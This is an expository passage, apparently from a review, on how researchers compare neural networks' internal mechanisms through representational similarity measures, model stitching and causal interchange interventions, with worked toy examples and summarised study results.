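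Whether the disc and the torus count as different mechanisms is partly a matter of definition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family, because the disc is a flattened torus, and see this as support for universality. However, the flattened version does not record which number came first, and it brings nearly opposite pairs together at the centre. With all but one frequency removed, a network with a disc should fail mainly on those pairs, as the Pizza network did, but a network with a torus need not. The torus is also a workable way to compute the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose units have independent phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

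Networks trained from different seeds also differ in the frequencies they use. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five main frequencies, spread about evenly over the possible values. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which each unit starts with a mixture of frequencies, and the starting strength and phases of each frequency determine which one comes to dominate during training. Because 59 is prime, renumbering the inputs turns any single frequency into any other, so McCracken and colleagues can treat units with different frequencies as equivalent. The choice of frequencies still affects which wrong answers come closest to the correct one.

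Researchers still use both accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task can be solved by several algorithms, and also cites the work that unifies them. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, including permutations, for which researchers have proposed rival algorithms too.

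## Linear networks that compute one function with different representations

The dispute over modular addition was partly about the shapes that inputs form inside a network, such as a disc or a torus. These shapes are features of the network's representation, which is the pattern of activity that each input produces in a layer. Researchers often compare representations to judge whether two networks work alike, and neuroscientists compare them with brain activity. For linear networks, which have no ReLU units, researchers can calculate exactly how much a network's function determines its representation.

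### Stretching a hidden layer

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights and then by another:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden layer's activity from h to Gh. The output stays the same because W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x. G can reorder the hidden units, or rotate, stretch or mix their activity. Apart from reordering, most of these changes would alter the function of a ReLU network.

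Suppose the network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so each layer passes its input on unchanged. Call this the balanced network. Applying G = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1, gives a stretched network that computes the same function.

| | Balanced | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
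| W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Hidden activity for the input (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden distance from (1, 1) to (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hidden distance from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) | 2 | 20 |

The two networks respond differently to noise in their weights. If every weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the average squared error in the output is, to first order,

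error ≈ σ² · ( E‖x‖² · ‖W₂‖² + m · E‖W₁x‖² )

where m is the number of outputs, E is an average over inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The term with W₂ comes from noise in W₁, which W₂ then amplifies. The other term comes from noise in W₂, which the hidden activity multiplies. If both inputs have mean zero and variance 1, the balanced network's error is (2·2 + 2·2)σ² = 8σ². The stretched network's is (2·100.01 + 2·100.01)σ², or about 400σ².

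### Two measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It avoids matching units by comparing inputs with one another inside each network. In the notation of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the score is

RSA = s_out( v(S), v(S′) ), with S_ij = s_in(h_i, h_j)

The inner function s_in compares a network's activity for inputs i and j. Applying it to every pair of inputs gives a matrix S for one network and S′ for the other. The list v(S) contains one entry for each pair, and the outer function s_out compares v(S) with v(S′).

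The four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have mean zero and variance 1, and form six pairs. In the balanced network, the hidden distances are 2 for four pairs and 2.83 for the other two. In the stretched network, they are 0.2, 20 and 20.001, each for two pairs. The Pearson correlation between the two networks' distances is 0.50, but the Spearman correlation is 0.87, because it uses ranks, which give the gap between 20 and 20.001 the same weight as the gap between 0.2 and 20. An RSA score therefore means little unless its author names both the distance measure and the type of correlation.

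Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y hold the hidden activity of two networks, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

For the four inputs, XᵀX = 4I, YᵀX = 4G and YᵀY = 4G², so CKA = 100.01/(√2 · 100), or about 0.71. This is almost the lowest score possible here, although it looks fairly high on a scale from 0 to 1. With two hidden units, the score can't fall below 1/√2, however far G stretches the balanced network.

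| Measure | Reordering units | Rotating the layer | Scaling all units equally | Scaling units separately | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with distances and Pearson correlation | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | 0.71 |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | 1.00 |

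The original version of RSA uses Pearson correlation as the inner function, so rotating a representation can change the score. CCA, an older statistical method, ignores every invertible linear change, which seems right for networks whose next layer can undo such a change. Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA ignores too much. When a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, a measure of this kind generally gives all representations the same score. They also noted that gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, though not to rotation.

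Because the matrix G in the example only rescales two units, the balanced and stretched networks take the same steps in different encodings. Their representations still differ under both RSA and CKA, so a low similarity score is not by itself evidence that two networks use different algorithms.

### What ties a representation to its task

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived equations for all the two-layer linear networks that reach the lowest possible training error, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. They divided these solutions into a general class and three narrower classes that each minimize an additional quantity. In the table, H is the hidden activity for all the training inputs.

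| Class | Quantity minimized | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

The balanced network belongs to all four classes because no weights that compute its function have a sum of squares below 4. The stretched network, whose sum of squares is about 200, belongs only to the general and least-squares classes.

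To show how much hidden representations can vary in the first two classes, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm class, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm class, the representations reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

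Two networks can also have the same representation but compute different functions. If we keep W₁ in the balanced network and change W₂ from I to −I, the hidden layer stays the same and every output changes sign. RSA and CKA both give the two networks' hidden layers a perfect similarity score, even though their outputs differ for every input except zero.

Braun and colleagues then asked which advantages would force a network to represent the structure of its task. Neither robustness to input noise nor good generalization does. Noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², and error on new data also depends only on the product W₂W₁. Both errors are therefore the same for the balanced and stretched networks, and for any other choice of G.

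Robustness to weight noise does. After scaling the noise suitably in each layer, they proved that the expected loss is

(‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where P is the number of training examples and c does not depend on the weights. Only the minimum representation-norm class minimizes this loss, and its similarities are unique. (Robustness to weight noise is also related to how much weight space a solution occupies.) These theorems describe the solutions that exist, whatever the training method, so they don't show that training finds the robust ones.

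When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions that compute the same function, RSA scores involving a least-squares network fluctuated unpredictably. Scores between networks in the two minimum-norm classes stayed constant, but they were imperfect when the two networks came from different classes.

Nonlinear networks can also make the same predictions with different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. This procedure preserved only the predicted classes, so they also took eight trained networks and tested four weight changes that leave the outputs on the training data exactly the same.

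| Change | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units | Unchanged | Worse |
| Add units that have no outgoing weights | Unchanged | Worse |
| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | Unchanged | Somewhat worse |
| Alter input weights in directions absent from the training images | Worse | Unchanged |

Without noise, none of the changes increased the test error. The added units also show a weakness of similarity scores, which count all the activity in a layer, even activity that never reaches the output.

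### When similar representations imply similar function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Their definition of functional similarity differs from the one used in the paper with the networks that share a hidden layer and give opposite outputs, so the two results only appear to conflict.

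Almudévar and Ortega call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about the correct answer Y beyond what Z₁ provides. If this and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) are both zero, neither representation contains anything about the answer that the other lacks. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y. If the correct answer is a function of the input, two representations with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The converse is false, because two networks can keep everything relevant to the answer and discard different irrelevant details.

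Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity by what an ideal final layer could read from a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues compare the networks' actual outputs. A hidden layer that feeds −I could equally well feed I, so networks with opposite outputs count as functionally similar under this definition. Both theorems are therefore correct. Klabunde and colleagues make the compatible point that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference.

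No real final layer can extract every kind of information, so Almudévar and Ortega also define usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of functions can extract. To score how similar two representations are, they measure how much of the variance in each one a function from that family can reconstruct from the other, and take the lower of the two results. The balanced and stretched networks score 1 if the family contains all linear maps, and 0.51 if it contains only rotations with uniform scaling. So whether their representations count as similar depends on which functions the next layer can compute.

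The theorem assumes perfect similarity, so Almudévar and Ortega tested imperfect cases with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of high functional similarity. Many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar. In networks without convolutional layers, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91) correlated strongly with the score based on rotations and uniform scaling.

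### Training histories that leave a trace

Braun and colleagues deliberately constructed their alternative representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for differences left by ordinary training. The study used 20 pairs of small image classifiers, and the two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for 10,000 updates.

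Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, which happened for sixteen pairs. At that point, their average CKA over two hidden layers was about 0.86, and they gave different answers to 3.06% of images. The matched pairs therefore computed different functions, so the experiment doesn't isolate a difference in representation the way the linear example does. After the 10,000 updates, all the networks averaged about 98.5% accuracy and partners disagreed on 2.74% of images. If both figures refer to the same images, partners rarely made the same mistake, since two networks that are each wrong on 1.5% of images can disagree on at most 3%.

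The difference did not fade with more training. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates, average CKA was 0.81. The difference also appeared when both halves of the early training contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated. Mutlu then froze the networks and trained new final layers on their hidden activity. With 500 labelled images per digit, networks with either history reached practically equal accuracy, so both representations contained the information needed for the task. With only 50 per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did better by about 0.6 points.

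Replacing ReLU with a variant that passes on a small fraction of negative values raised the final CKA in all five pairs tested, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause. Mutlu did not train pairs with the same history but a different image order within it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks.

### Whether large models converge

Although networks can compute the same function with different representations, separately trained models often have similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper measures how similar two models are by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the share they have in common.

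Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, giving pictures to the image models and the pictures' captions to the language models. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the image models, and more detailed captions increased the similarity. But the highest similarity score in the main comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

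They suggested three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to reach a shared optimum, and training favours simple solutions. The linear example shows a limit to the argument from many tasks. Adding tasks to a linear network adds rows to W₂ and requires the hidden layer to keep more information, but any invertible G still leaves every output unchanged.

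Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. For d units and n inputs, CKA between unrelated representations is roughly proportional to d/n, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also look more alike if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs and recalculating the score, which shows how high it gets by chance.

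After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, even when one was an image model and the other a language model, but they no longer agreed on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Chance affects neighbour scores less than it affects measures of overall geometry. With k neighbours among n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

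*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, so shared architecture can produce high similarity without any learning. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses may conflict only because they use different criteria of similarity. A philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies to both hypotheses, because correlations between patterns of activity are not enough to establish what those patterns represent.

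Linear networks offer a possible reason for convergence that none of the three proposed causes covers. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks placed between fixed layers. Almost all of the solutions with minimum loss have dissimilar representations, because of the freedom to insert G. But training in small random batches, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), acts approximately as if it minimized

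L + η · E‖∇ℓ‖²

where L is the average loss, η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient for a single example. At every minimum of this combined loss, all the layers of both networks have the same representation, apart from rotation and scaling. This holds even if the networks have different depths and see differently transformed inputs.

In a plain two-layer network whose labels contain equal, independent noise in every output, the added penalty is proportional to the error from weight noise calculated earlier, so it is 50 times as large for the stretched network as for the balanced one. SGD then favours the solutions most robust to weight noise, which links the theorem to Braun and colleagues' result.

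The theorem describes the minima of an approximate loss and does not prove that SGD reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that prevent perfect alignment. With infinitely small steps and no randomness, training keeps W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant, so it cannot turn the stretched network into the balanced one. Transforming the labels or giving each network relevant information that the other lacks also breaks the alignment. Weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights, breaks it too. It leads to the minimum weight-norm class, where the representation depends on the statistics of the inputs, so networks that see the same data in different forms represent it differently.

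## Joining half of one network to half of another

CKA and similar scores compare two hidden layers, but they do not test whether the rest of either network could use the other's activity. Stitching tests this by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measuring how well the combination performs. Researchers first took high accuracy as evidence that the two networks work alike, but they later got equally high accuracy by joining networks that rely on different features, and even by replacing the first network with random noise.

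### How a stitch works

Researchers start with two trained networks and freeze both, so that their weights no longer change. They keep the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of the other (the receiver), and place a small new layer, the stitch, between them. For a sender f and a receiver g, the joined network is

F(x) = g_{>m}( s( f_{≤ℓ}(x) ) )

Here f_{≤ℓ} is the sender up to layer ℓ, g_{>m} is the receiver after layer m, and s is the stitch, the only part that training changes. Most experiments join matching layers, so that ℓ = m. The stitching penalty compares the best joined network with the receiver alone:

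penalty = min over s in S of L(F) − L(g)

L is the loss or error rate on the task, and S is the set of permitted stitches. If the penalty is zero or negative, the receiver does at least as well with the sender's early layers as with its own.

A stitch S that is too powerful could learn the task by itself, but without any stitch, joining even two copies of the same network would fail if one copy's units were reordered. The usual compromise is an affine map, which multiplies the activity by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In image classifiers, where a layer's activity forms a grid of positions, the stitch applies the same map at every position.

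An affine stitch can undo the difference between the balanced and stretched linear networks. For the input (1, 1), the stretched network's hidden layer holds (10, 0.1), from which the balanced network's second half would produce a wrong answer. The stitch diag(0.1, 10) turns this back into (1, 1), so the penalty is zero. If S contained only rotations and uniform scaling, no stitch would work.

### The founding experiments

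Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether the differences between retrained networks are real or only apparent. Their hybrid networks, or "Franken-CNNs", approached the accuracy of the originals in many cases. The early layers could even come from a network trained on a different task.

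Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, set two extreme possibilities against each other. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks have roughly the same ones. Their results favoured the second:

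- Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds joined at every layer, with penalties of at most 3 percentage points.
- Networks that had learned their features without labels joined to ordinary classifiers with penalties of at most 5 points.
- The first half of a network trained only to separate animals from objects worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half.
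- Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task. They concluded that training tends to reach solutions with "essentially the same internal representations".

In the same year, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways to fit the stitch. Task-loss matching trains it to make the joined network's final answers right. Direct matching ignores the answers and minimizes the average of

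‖ s(f_{≤ℓ}(x)) − g_{≤m}(x) ‖²

which is the squared distance between the stitch's output and the activity that the receiver's own early layers would have produced. With task-loss matching, small CIFAR-10 classifiers joined almost perfectly at most layers, and the worst junction still kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did worse and failed at several layers.

They also joined networks that label 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, such as those in the CelebA collection. The table gives the joined network's accuracy as a share of the receiver's.

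| Sender trained on | Fitting method | Early junction | Middle junction | Late junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, different seed | Task loss | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.1% |
| Faces, different seed | Direct | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | Task loss | 99.6% | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | Direct | 95.9% | 93.5% | 95.6% |

Always giving the more common answer for each attribute would score 87.6% on the same scale, so these figures look better than they are. At the late junction, the ImageNet sender kept only about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over that rule.

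In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower the CKA at the junction while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with about 0.9 for ordinary stitches between different networks, and accuracy hardly changed. The receiver could evidently work with activity quite unlike its own.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that affine stitches also preserve performance between language models of the same family, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The paper uses these stitches to transfer features found in a small model to a larger one.

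### Stitches between distant layers

A good stitch does not show that two layers do the same job, because layers at very different depths can join well. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of layers in each of 16 small image classifiers to every block in each of the others. When late layers of one network fed into much earlier layers of another, the combined network reached close to 90% accuracy, almost as high as the original networks. Joining early layers to much later ones generally did not work.

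Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might retain enough information about the image, or at least its class, for the receiver to process it again. Or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver by producing activity that never occurs in the receiver in normal use but that it still labels correctly. When they compared the stitched activity with the receiver's usual activity, the differences were usually in the direction expected from hacking, but were too small and inconsistent to confirm it.

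The toy networks for |x| show how a stitch can do this. Network A has the hidden values p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Network B computes 1 − u + 2v, where u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x). The stitch

u = 1 + p − q, v = p

makes the joined network output 1 − (1 + p − q) + 2p = p + q, which is |x|. Between −1 and 1, u and v have exactly the values that B would have computed itself. For x = −3, however, the stitch sets u to −2, which no ReLU unit can produce, and the joined network outputs 3. B alone outputs 1. On the training range the penalty is zero, although A and B are different functions.

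Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence of such unfamiliar activity in real networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, and checked how often each method rated the correct layer as the most similar. The correct layer was the layer itself when they compared layers within one network, and the layer in the same position when they compared two networks.

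| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct stitching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve. Task-loss stitching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Near ties may explain part of this, since distant layers often scored just as high, but a score with so many near ties is a poor way to identify what a layer does.

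Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognize unusual activity at each layer. In most cases the detectors completely separated the activity that task-loss stitches produced from the receiver's normal activity. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and started out changing nothing. Direct matching produced normal-looking activity whenever it reached high accuracy.

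### Joining a network that uses colour to one that uses shape

The most direct test is to join networks whose features are known in advance. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained four kinds of ResNet-18 on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, varying which cue predicted the correct label. They trained and tested the stitches on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so shape and colour indicated the same label. The table shows the results for a junction near the start of the network, averaged over five starting points.

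| Network | Cue that predicted the label in its training | Accuracy alone | As sender to the Digit network | As receiver from the Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Shape and colour | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | Shape | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | Colour, with irrelevant digits present | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | Colour, with no digits present | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

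The Digit network scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with the Colour network's early layers, a penalty of −2.1 points. The usual interpretation, that the two networks are compatible and the Colour network has better early layers, leads to a contradiction when applied to other pairs. The Digit network's early layers raised the Colour-Only network from 68.6% to 98.5%, and the Colour-Only network's early layers also improved the Digit network, so each would need to have better early layers than the other. Joining the Digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the stitch did more than translate. The stitch had been trained on images whose colour revealed the answer, and it could pass that cue to a receiving network that had learned to ignore it.

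The two networks could score equally while using different mechanisms because the digit and the background colour never conflicted in the test images. The Digit network should classify a 7 on the background colour paired with 3 as a 7, while the Colour network should classify it as a 3.

The Colour network's early layers may still carry the digit's shape, even though its later layers ignore it. To rule out any leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They took receivers trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour. The joined networks labelled the colours with 100% accuracy at every junction, compared with the receivers' 99.0% on their own digits. This test departs from the original method because the receivers had never learned the task used to train the stitch.

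Smith and colleagues attribute the result to clustering. If the sender's activity forms a tight cluster for each class, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label. An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points span nine dimensions. To test this explanation, they replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, and these also joined successfully to the Digit network. With 1,000 random clusters and an ImageNet classifier as receiver, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest junctions but reached 100% at the last three. Spreading the clusters out lowered accuracy, as the explanation predicts.

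They found similar cases with real data. An ImageNet classifier joined to the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, although the birdsong network scored only 78.0% on its own task. This result is weak evidence about the birdsong network, because an affine stitch followed by a linear last layer is itself a linear classifier. But a network trained on images without useful texture reached at most 49.2% when joined to a standard ImageNet classifier, which scores 76.1% alone.

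Untrained senders also often joined successfully on the coloured digits, and they reached 100% on the plain colours. By the standard of Bansal and colleagues' untrained-sender control, the stitch was therefore too powerful for these easy tasks, although it had passed on CIFAR-10. This makes the coloured digits weaker evidence against the earlier results. But researchers often don't know whether their data contain an equally easy cue, and Smith and colleagues point out that no procedure can determine when stitching is safe to use.

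### Checking what each network ignores

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) fitted the stitch using synthetic images. They made each one by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the sender's activity at the junction nearly matched its activity for a real training image. They then trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own response to the synthetic image, and tested it on ordinary images. If both networks discard the same details, the receiver responds to the synthetic image as it would to the real one, and the stitch learns a useful map. If the sender discards something the receiver uses, the receiver responds differently to the two images, and the stitch learns the wrong map.

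In the main test, the receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and one sender had learned from images in which coloured pixels revealed the class. The two appeared highly similar at deep layers under ordinary stitching, even with direct matching, so avoiding unusual activity does not fully solve the problem. With the synthetic images, similarity quickly fell to chance. It fell much less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random seed.

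Ordinary stitching had earlier rated networks trained to resist small, deliberate alterations of their inputs as similar to standard networks. The new method showed differences between the two groups and rated the resistant networks as most similar to one another. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard exists for checking such scores, and they tested only image classifiers.

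Even this version tests which differences between inputs matter to a network, not the steps it takes. Toy network A has a different hidden pattern for every x, so no synthetic input can make the stitch fail. The third toy network, C, has B's two hidden units plus one more, and the stitch from A to B also works for C if it sets the extra unit to zero. A and C therefore pass the test perfectly, although they take different steps.

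### What failure and success can support

A failed stitch may mean that no suitable map exists, or only that training did not find one. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound. They found that stitches starting from the direct-matching solution did consistently well, while random starts sometimes got stuck. In one of Smith and colleagues' networks, repeated attempts to join the same kind of random clusters gave accuracies from 40% to 80%. Failure is more informative if several starts fail and the same kind of stitch succeeds between two networks that differ only in their random seed. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two layers differ, because this method has so many ways to succeed. Like the similarity scores of Almudévar and Ortega, the difference is relative to the kinds of stitch allowed.

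A successful stitch shows that the sender's activity contains the information the receiver needs to label the test data, and that an affine map can convert it into a form the receiver can use. That is enough for engineers who want to reuse parts of networks, but it gives little evidence about details that the labels don't require. To claim that two networks use the same features, researchers should also check that an untrained sender fails on the same data, and that the joined network agrees with the receiver on inputs where the possible cues conflict. The stitch from A to B fails the second check at x = −3.

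## Intervening on networks to compare their algorithms

Stitching cannot distinguish the toy networks A and C, although they take different steps. A stricter test is to write down an algorithm, change the activity inside a network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers use this test for two questions that are easy to confuse: whether two networks work differently, and whether a single network has only one correct description. If several algorithms fit the same network, finding the Clock algorithm in one network and the Pizza algorithm in another does not prove that they work differently.

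### Swapping activity between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the test in three steps. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, match each variable to a location in the network, and check whether the location plays the same role as the variable. They check this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity at the location. Then they run it on another input, the base, replace the activity at that location with the recorded values, and let the network finish. If the output always matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

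For example, suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z. For the base (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The source (4, 5, 6) has x + y = 9, so after the swap the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. But one successful swap proves little. Swapping a location that held y + z or x + z would also give 12, because each number is 3 larger in the source than in the base. The source (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the three cases, giving 13 if the location holds x + y, 16 if it holds y + z, and 15 if it holds x + z.

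| Quantity held at the location | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ_b Σ_s [ network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s) ]

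Here b is the base, s is the source, N is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on a difficult test of logical inference. A BERT model, which scored 88%, partly followed the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, while a recurrent network, which scored 46%, showed no sign of following it. The method can thus reveal a difference between networks, although these two also differed in performance.

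It also distinguishes A from C, which always perform equally well. With −0.5 as the base and 2 as the source, swapping the unit ReLU(x) makes A output 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and C output 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

In this case each variable has its own unit. Real networks often spread a variable over many units, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines a distributed version of the swap. Researchers apply a reversible map to a layer's activity, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and undo the map. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train the map, usually a rotation, to make the swaps succeed.

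### How many explanations one network allows

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways.

One search began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. For each circuit, it listed every way to read the units as logic gates consistent with their activity. A unit can have several readings. For example, a unit that outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are 1 is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75. The other search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for locations where every swap succeeded.

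| What they counted in the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Readings in total | 45,543 |
| Mappings with an IIA of 1, for the two algorithms together | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect mappings, so the swaps did not determine either the algorithm or its location.

Larger networks had more readings and more perfect mappings. With two units in each hidden layer, the medians were 38 and 8. With five units, they were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

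Some of these explanations are nearly the same. In an appendix, they list 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two agree on the value of every unit for every input. They differ only in what the final gate would output if both of its inputs were 0, which never happens in normal use. A swap can create that combination and so distinguish the two readings. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR that they tried on the same network, only four had mappings that passed every swap. Swaps therefore rule out many explanations that fit the network's ordinary activity, but can still leave more than one.

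Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. An engineer who only needs to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which make identical predictions.

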